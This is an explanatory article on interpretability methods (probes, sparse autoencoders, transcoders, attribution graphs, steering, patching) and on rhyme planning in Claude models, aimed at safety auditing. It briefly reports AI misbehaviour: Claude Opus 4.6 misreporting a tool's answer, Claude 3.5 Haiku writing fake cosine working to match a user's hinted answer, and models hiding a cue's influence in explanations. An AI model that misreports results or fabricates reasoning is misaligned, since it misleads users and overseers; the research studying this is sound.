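# Safety-relevant concepts found in large language models but not in smaller ones

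## How researchers look inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. Nobody can tell what the model has learned just by looking at these numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which concepts a model represents and how those representations lead to what it writes. Safety researchers care about this because a model's output can leave out things they want to know, such as whether the model has detected that someone is testing it. Researchers first developed most interpretability tools on small models, some with a single layer, but the models whose safety is in question are far bigger. If the bigger models represent concepts that the small ones do not, how well a tool works on small models is weaker evidence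 of how well it will work on bigger ones.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, 80 in DeepMind's Chinchilla. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers talk about "directions" in a model's activations because each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number.

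A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which consists of neurons, processes information within each position. Each part adds its result to a running total for that token, called the residual stream, and later layers read from this total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure what each part contributed to it.

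This section uses one example to explain all the tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. It may have worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step, or it may have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. Both would produce the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the output alone which one happened.

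### Why neurons seemed the wrong place to look

It is hard to understand a language model by noting what each neuron responds to, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent each concept with its own nearly perpendicular direction. Two concepts interfere slightly when they appear together, but this is uncommon because most concepts are absent from most text.

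In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. These networks learned from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Much of the field still went on to assume that real networks store features in a similar way. In this literature, a "feature" is therefore usually a direction in the activations, or a unit in a second network, that responds to one recognisable concept, and it need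 not be a neuron.

The main current objection to superposition comes from Cammarata, who helped build the original case for it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the classic examples were misread and that most neurons are legible. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function. If it holds up, researchers could read large models directly and skip many of the methods described below. The essay also compares image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate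 neurons for specific cars. That would mean larger models have finer-grained concepts, but it leaves open whether they also have entirely new kinds of concepts.

### The tools, and what each one shows

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. The tools differ in whether they give evidence that information is present or that the model uses it.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from activations. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could collect activations from many prompts about American cities, label each with its state, and train the probe to name the state. If the probe then returned "Texas", the activations would contain that information, but the model might not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict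 many of its future outputs, even though counting by twos takes no planning. Probes also need labels, so researchers must think of a property before they can look for it.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

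Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training reduces both the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activations and a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts where it is most active. On the Dallas prompt, they would hope to find a "Texas" feature. Like the probe, this would show that information about Texas is present in the activation, but researchers would not have had to decide beforehand to look for Texas.

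A **transcoder** applies the same method to a step of computation. It predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input through sparse, readable features, whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. Lindsey and colleagues used a variant with 30 million features, each of which can write to all later layers, and on the Dallas prompt they found groups of features for "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". This yields only a hypothesis about how the model uses these concepts, because the transcoder can reach the right output by a different route from the original model.

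An **attribution graph** joins these features into a diagram of what caused what on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoder features, hold the attention patterns fixed as they were on that prompt, and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With those parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a connecting weight, and each feature's input is the sum of the arrows coming into it. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The Dallas graph showed both of the suspected mechanisms: "Dallas" led to "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin", and a shortcut ran alongside this path. But the graph describes the replacement model, so it too is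 only a hypothesis about how the real model works. It also doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did.

**Steering** tests such a proposal by adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing what changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model uses the state features, because swapping them should have had no effect if it relied on the shortcut alone. Some swaps, in which the new concept was not an American state, needed a much stronger push. The stronger the push, the weaker the evidence about how the model works without intervention.

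**Activation patching** also intervenes in the model's computation, but it does so with an activation saved from another run. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain it using two prompts that differ in one key respect. With the Dallas example, a researcher would run the model on the same sentence about Oakland, save one activation, and insert it at the same place in the Dallas run. If the answer changed to "Sacramento", that would show that the activation carries the state and that the model uses it. Patching needs no dictionary of features, but it locates the information without describing it, and an important component can appear to have no effect when another one compensates for it.

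*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. The text is evidence that a concept is present in the activation, but showing that the language model uses the concept still requires an intervention.

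### From one-layer models to Claude Opus 4.6

Early research on the inner workings of language models used small models. Lieberum and colleagues, writing in 2023, cite work on two-layer models with no MLP blocks and a 2022 study of how the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model.

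Lieberum and colleagues then took patching and related methods to Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and they chose an ability that its smaller sibling lacked. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing gives. The 70-billion version managed 68%. On a made-up task that required no knowledge, only matching an option to its letter, the large model alone beat chance. (They suspected that the gap came from multiple-choice questions being rare in the training data, not from any deep difficulty.)

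Methods from much smaller models found where an ability new to the large model was located, but only partly explained what the components there represented. Forty-five components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer, and patching all of them together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some attention heads seemed to represent "the Nth item in a list", which explained their behaviour when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly explained it when the labels were random letters.

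In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders, which had worked on a one-layer model, would also work on a large one, or whether large models might operate in a fundamentally different way. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. The method worked: many features were readable, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour as their labels suggested. Some features represented deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent lying without lying. The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of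 ten million tokens.

Attribution graphs followed in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues developed them on a small 18-layer model before moving to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the small model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for half of a set of test prompts, which were limited to those the original completed correctly but without very high confidence. On Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including one where the model picked a rhyme before starting the line. They call their published cases a biased sample, so a mechanism missing from their graphs may still be in the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Haiku because Anthropic keeps its parameters private. Hanna and Ameisen's study of the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, was the largest of this kind on open models when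 it appeared.

By February 2026, these tools had become part of the checks before a release. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, along with an "activation oracle", a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. One case from the audit shows why finding an active feature is not enough to establish that it caused the model's output. A software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. The attribution graph suggested that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result overrode the tool's. Features for deception became active only after the model had written the number. On this evidence they did not cause the false report, though they may well reflect the model registering that it was false.

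A sparse autoencoder fits the model that supplied its activations, so researchers generally have to train a new one for each model. They can reuse the training method and bring some confidence in reading the results, which they earn mostly on concepts they already know how to recognise, such as Texas or the Golden Gate Bridge. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, worry about "unknown unknowns", new tendencies that no existing evaluation covers. A concept that first appears in a larger model could be one of these. It might fall in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or it might have its own feature among millions that nobody has examined. It is therefore an open question how much a tool's success on one model lets researchers conclude about a larger model that may contain new concepts.

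## What it takes to say a concept is absent from a smaller model

Suppose a hotel chain uses a large language model to answer guests' messages. Researchers find a feature in the model that activates when a guest seems to have invented a complaint, and suppressing it makes the replies more generous. They then search a smaller model, find nothing similar, and report that the smaller model lacks the concept.

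A report that a smaller model lacks a concept, such as the difference between invented and real complaints, could mean four things. The model's activations may not be enough to tell the two kinds of complaint apart. A probe may be able to tell them apart, but the model doesn't use the difference. The model may use the difference in some conversations and not in others. Or it may have the same feature as the large model, and the search missed it. If the search missed the feature, the small model was suitable for developing tools to detect it. If the model doesn't use the difference, nobody could have used the small model to study how the concept changes a reply.

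### When no decoder finds the information

Strictly speaking, information about a prompt is almost never missing from a model's activations. Write $T$ for the property of interest (whether the guest invented the complaint), $S$ for the text, and $R$ for the activations the model computes from it. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the text cannot add information about $T$, so

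$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S),$$

and the two sides are equal whenever someone could recover the text from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses this inequality to argue that, under a very mild assumption, the representations in BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The same should hold for a small model and a large one that read the same complaint. What can differ is how hard a decoder has to work to get the information out. A claim that the information is unreadable therefore has to name the decoder. It might say that no linear probe at any layer beats chance on the small model, although the same kind of probe with the same amount of training data succeeds on the large one.

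A probe may fail to find a concept even when the model represents it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether activations recorded before a language model chooses an action contain information about what would have followed an action it did not choose. The first probe did worse than a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, a probe could succeed without that information, because knowing which option the model had chosen could give away the right answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of small worlds, described in text, that had the same choice and the same remaining options but opposite right answers. A decoder that knew only the choice and the options could be right at most half the time.

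The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, even though it had passed its positive controls (checks that it could find something it should find). Sion still does not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the path not taken, because the result shows only that this probe did not find one in the cases tested.

### When a probe can read it but the model does not use it

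In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model counts by twos. A probe can predict the number three places ahead just by learning that 4 goes with 10, even though the model may not represent 10 until it has written 8.

Hanna and Ameisen also found the problem in real models. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four animals was coming, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been using the information the probe detected, the second animal should have appeared. In every model they tested, it appeared in under 10% of cases, and the original animal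 usually stayed. They acknowledge that a plan spread over several tokens could survive this swap, but they think planning is unlikely here because a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce many other animals just as well as a fox.

A model that doesn't use a concept at one position in the text may still use it at another. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that the coming rhyme could be read at the line break in the largest models of three families. Patching showed that only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that position, while the others took the rhyme from the last word of the line.

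A probe may also be reading something other than the concept on its label. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof, which carries over to the hotel. Let $T$ be 1 if the guest invented the complaint and 0 if not, and let $N$ be 1 if the guest demands a refund. Compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N.$$

Under $s_2$, invented complaints score 1 or 1.5 and genuine ones score 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every invented complaint above every genuine one, so both look perfect. But if an honest guest adds a demand for a refund, only $s_2$ changes.

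The effect was large in some of Klein's experiments. Klein trained probes on restaurant reviews in which praise for the service usually came with praise for the food, then rewrote only what a review said about the food. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, even among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Most of this effect went away when the training data did not link the two. Klein describes the result as narrower than "probes are invalid". It concerns what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes. This matters for comparisons between models because a probe that works only on the large model may have picked up a correlated property there, and a probe that works on both may be detecting the refund demand in each.

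Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses a concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual true-or-false questions wrongly. They took a probe for truthfulness in the model and broke its direction into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features that were important only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So even a probe whose direction affects behaviour can consist mostly of features that have little effect on the model's answers.

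Intervention experiments also need controls. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models almost never mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models still used their representation of the cue while explaining. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the apparent evidence did not depend on which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh proposes that a positive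 result should have to exceed a control of this kind, and that a negative result supports only the verdict "not established".

To argue convincingly that a small model has information about a concept but does not use it, a study needs a probe that passes Klein's test. It also needs to show that intervening wherever the probe works does not change the output. Finally, it needs to show that the same intervention changes the output for a concept the model is known to use, since otherwise the intervention may have been too weak.

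### When the model uses it only sometimes

A model may use a concept on one prompt but not on a very similar one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme in the other half or their transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

More prompts and more interventions can separate these explanations. In the mid-sized Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found far more active features for an upcoming word when the model chose the right article before it ("a" or "an") than when it chose the wrong one. Boosting these features on the failed prompts improved the answers, which suggests that the rest of the mechanism was present but the features were not active enough to trigger it. Researchers who had tried only a few of the failed prompts could easily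 have concluded that these models had no such mechanism.

A small model may use a concept only in some contexts. Researchers can easily miss this because they often test the small model with the prompts that brought out the concept in the large one. Those prompts may be too hard for the small model, or may not be ones on which it uses the concept. To show such partial use, researchers need a broad sample of prompts and an intervention that works on some of them and fails on others.

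### When the tool missed it

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked. Templeton and colleagues looked for a feature for each borough in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, and found them for only about 60%. Their search was fairly generous. They took the five most active features on the last token of a prompt naming the concept, had a model describe each one, and asked a person whether any description was specifically about that concept.

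A borough without its own feature may still have been represented in the activations, because the dictionary can also represent a specific thing by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

A larger dictionary can make a concept look new even when the model is the same. Researchers trained three dictionaries, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the same layer of one model. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no match among the nearby features of the smallest, and a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became eleven in the largest. If the researchers had trained the smallest dictionary on a small model and the largest on a big one, they might have concluded that only the big model had learned about earthquakes.

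A little probability theory shows how weak a failed search can be. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the small model has the feature, and let $s$ be the chance that the search finds a feature that is there. If the search never gives a false alarm, then after it finds nothing

$$P(\text{absent}) = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi(1-s)}.$$

Before a search, a concept might have a 50% chance of being absent from the small model. If the search finds 60% of what is there, as the borough search did if Sonnet has a feature for every borough, failing to find the concept raises that chance to only 71%. If the search finds 95% of what is there, the same failure raises it to 95%. Researchers therefore can't tell how strongly a failed search suggests absence until they have measured how often their search succeeds on concepts that the small model certainly has.

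### How large a dictionary a rare concept needs

Rare concepts are the ones a dictionary is most likely to miss. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data, and checked which of them had features. For each of the three dictionaries there was a frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature. It was always slightly below

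$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of features that ever become active. The 34-million dictionary had only about 12 million of these, so it had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens.

For a concept 100 times rarer, appearing once in 1.2 billion tokens, the rule gives a dictionary 100 times larger, with 1.2 billion live features. If about the same share of features were live, the full dictionary would need about 3.4 billion features. The computation needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the dictionary needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of data must also grow 100-fold, so training would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

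This pattern was observed in one layer of one model, and only for concepts with an unambiguous one-word name. Researchers can't count examples of a concept such as invented complaints by searching for a word. The study also left open whether the frequency that matters is the concept's frequency in the language model's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two were so similar. If it is the dictionary's, researchers could avoid much of the computation by training the dictionary on text rich in the concept they want, but they would have to know which concept to look for.

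Later work supports the link with frequency but suggests that enlarging the dictionary may not be enough to capture rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why common concepts come first. If each concept needs one slot in the dictionary, training reduces its error most by giving the slots to the most common concepts. But some concepts vary continuously, like positions around a circle, and an autoencoder can keep reducing its error by using more slots for finer pieces of the same circle. In one simulation, a single very common concept of this kind took up so many slots that a dictionary of 100 million slots covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their toy experiments, shapes that also varied in distance from the centre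 soon stopped taking up slots, so the problem may not arise in practice.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on an easier task than any real model offers. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 slots. Three of the four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. Yet all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look respectable. If a search finds only 9% of the features present, then by the formula above, failing to find a concept raises the probability that it is absent from 50% to 52%. The percentages may not carry over to real features, which may not be arranged like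 these random ones, but the result shows that a dictionary with room for every feature can still miss most of the rare ones.

A high reconstruction score can also hide large errors, because in some models a few extremely large activation values put up to 99.9% of all the variation along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report a case in which a dictionary explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. They also report that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one training run had no match in another. This is a serious problem when comparing a small model with a large one, because a feature can seem to be missing from one dictionary when the only difference is the training run. They found that removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back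 afterwards raised the share of top features that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

Rarity also causes autoencoders to miss concepts in domains other than language. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder trained on bird photographs learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had.

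Researchers can sometimes show that a tool has missed something without finding the missing feature. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", so a model about to write "bird" has to choose the right measure word first. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for features in Qwen-3 models, and found features for the coming noun but often none for the particular measure word. They swapped the noun features for those of another noun, once letting the later parts of the model respond and once holding the later features fixed. The measure word changed to match the new noun in up to about half of the trials when the later parts could respond, and the effect was around half as large when the later features were fixed. Something between the noun features and the output therefore carried part of the effect, even where the transcoder showed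 no feature for it.

### A new concept, or an old concept in a new role

In all four explanations, a model either has a concept or lacks it. Two models can also share a concept but use it differently.

In the hotel example, suppose both models have a "refund" feature. In the small model, it is active when a message mentions refunds, and it makes related words more likely. In the large model, it does the same, but it also becomes active when a guest begins to describe a leaking shower, before anyone has mentioned money, and it makes the model less likely to admit that the hotel was at fault. This is a new role for a concept the small model already has. The feature for invented complaints would be a new concept if no feature or combination of features in the small model separated invented complaints from genuine ones.

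Planning in poems seems to use an existing concept for a new purpose. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used to change a planned rhyme is also active on the word "green" in many kinds of ordinary text, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that planning features seem to just represent the planned word. A small model could easily have a feature for "green" without using it to plan a line. So structure in a smaller model counts as a counterpart only if it represents the same thing and plays the same causal role.

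The two cases call for different safety work. If the large model uses an old concept in a new role, a probe from the small model may still work, but researchers could misread its results. They would see "refund" activate and assume the guest had asked for one. Comparing the two models' feature lists would not reveal the change, because "refund" is on both, so they would have to trace what the feature causes. A new concept would not be on the small model's list, so no probe built from that list would be designed to detect it.

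A small model may arguably have a concept even if it has no single feature for it. For example, it may have features for "complaint" and "insincere" that are active together on invented complaints, in which case the larger model has only gained a single feature for the combination. Whether that counts as a new concept depends on whether the small model uses the two features together in the same way the larger model uses its one, and testing this requires an intervention.

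The table sets out the evidence that each explanation needs.

| Claim about the smaller model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No decoder finds the information | Probes of a stated kind fail at every layer, pass positive controls on the same model, and succeed on the larger model |
| A probe finds it, but the model does not use it | The probe is not reading a correlated property, and changing the activations it reads leaves the output alone, while the same intervention works for a concept the model does use |
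| The model uses it only in some contexts | Across a broad sample of prompts, interventions change the output on some and not on others |
| The model has it, and the tool missed it | Patching or another method that needs no dictionary shows an effect that the known features do not explain, or a larger or retrained dictionary finds the feature |

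## How Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can represent a word before writing it. The best-documented case is a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in smaller models. Their findings depend partly on what they count as planning.

### Forward and backward planning

In latent planning, a model plans in its activations without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for it. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and its activations represent a word $t$. In *forward planning*, this representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so at least one token comes in between. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to output words that lead up to $t$.

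The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. After processing "Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

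*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms a little differently. Forward planning is creating a representation that encodes properties of a later word, and backward planning is using that representation to generate the words leading up to that word. The paper counts planning as successful only if the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. Both definitions require researchers to examine the planned word and the words leading up to it.

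### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a newline. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Claude could have written most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then picked a last word that made sense and happened to rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model did not plan. They thought the attribution graph would have two parallel paths into the last word, one for meaning and one for sound.

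Important parts of the path to "rabbit" ran through the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active on the token "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features then activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the model reached the end of the line, the candidate features fed into others that promote saying "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for parts of the candidate words, including the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

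Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Haiku itself. They suppressed or activated features at the newline and recorded the final word. In one set of tests, the model had already written "His hunger was like a starving" and only had to finish the line. In the other, it wrote the whole second line, 500 times for each intervention. The table gives the most relevant endings they report.

| Change at the newline | Ending when most of the line is fixed | Ending when the model rewrites the line |
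|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
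| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

With most of the line fixed, suppressing "rabbit" shifted nearly all its probability to "habit", as one would expect if the model had been holding both words as candidates. Suppressing the rhyme sound instead led to "jaguar" and "cobra", which don't rhyme but still name animals that could be starving. Injecting a different rhyme sound led to "chimpanzee", which also fits that meaning. The final word therefore depended on representations of both sound and meaning, and the researchers could change the sound while the meaning stayed roughly the same.

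They also repeated the "green" intervention at each token in turn, and the model produced "green" only when they intervened at the newline. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a strong enough push towards "green" works at any token. It also identifies the newline as this couplet's planning site, roughly as Ma and Rui use the term, meaning a position where changing the activation redirects the output to another rhyme.

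### How the planned word changes the words before it

The evidence so far suggests forward planning, but a model could hold "rabbit" in its activations from the newline onwards without using it to write the rest of the line.

To check, the researchers made a second attribution graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it, where they promoted a group of features that are active just before comparisons, such as in "like a". These made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after the model had written "His hunger was", the line continued "a powerful habit". Hunger can be described directly as a habit, but relating it to a rabbit requires a comparison. Changing the planned word therefore changed the grammar of the words leading up to it, which is an example of backward planning.

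The results for "green" also suggest that the model writes towards a planned ending, since such a model should reach that ending more often when it can choose the whole line. When the line was fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving", the model wrote "green" as the next word in 17% of completions and after another word in a further 24%. When it could rewrite the line, 73% of lines ended in "green", such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", even though the researchers pushed it towards "green" only a third as strongly. The comparison is loose, though, because they also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" less strongly when the model could rewrite the line.

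Some lines fit this account less well. About a third of the rewritten lines ended in "it", as in "he just had to have it", and suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" barely changed that share. The model may plan these endings with features that the researchers did not suppress, or it may improvise them.

The researchers then took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If there were 50 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, given sampling error alone. For the opening "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the paper's listed successes ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the injected feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

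The 70% figure comes from injecting words, so it is evidence that Haiku can write towards an injected word in many poems, but not that it had planned a word of its own in each of them. Suppressing a word shows that the model was already using it, but the suppression results that Lindsey and colleagues describe come from the carrot couplet.

They also found a form of backward planning in arithmetic, which has more obvious consequences for safety. They asked Haiku for floor(5cos(23423)), which is five times a cosine, rounded down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. The attribution graph suggested that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine, so that its working would arrive at 4. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the cosine it gave away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the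 user's answer to 1, 2 or 3, the working changed to match. Someone who read only the working would have thought Haiku had calculated the cosine. The target here came from the prompt, whereas in the poem the model had to come up with "rabbit" itself. The graph also didn't explain why the model used the hint at all.

### How far the evidence on Haiku goes

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that planning occurs in the examples they show, which they chose from the roughly one quarter of prompts where their graphs gave a satisfying account. They think it is probably more widespread. They found no features for a planned word in half of the poems. If Haiku can write towards an injected word in most poems, the transcoder may have missed the plan in that half, or the model may have had the ability to write towards a planned word but not used it.

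The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows that information from the newline reached the later words but not why the model attended to the newline. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a later paper, raises an objection to the cross-layer transcoders used to make these graphs. It describes a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the toy model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects, and the usual sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. If it happened in Haiku, the path from "it" to the rhyming sound to "rabbit" might have more steps than the graph shows, or different ones.

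Much of this does not undermine the main finding, because the interventions also support it. Changing the "rabbit" features at the newline changed both the ending of the line and the words before it, whatever the exact mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues treat such changes in the model's actual output as their most important check, partly because their method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the features they measure.

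### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text. Its description of the activation at the newline after "grab it" mentioned rabbits, habits and carrots several times, and suggested that the verse would end with a rabbit. The description also contained invented details, including a line about painting in a white jacket, so the researchers read such descriptions for recurring themes rather than specific details.

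To test whether the model used this plan, they edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the NLA rebuild an activation from each version. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the model's real activation $h$ at the newline only, and at a single layer:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{h}_{\text{edit}} - \tilde{h}_{\text{orig}}$$

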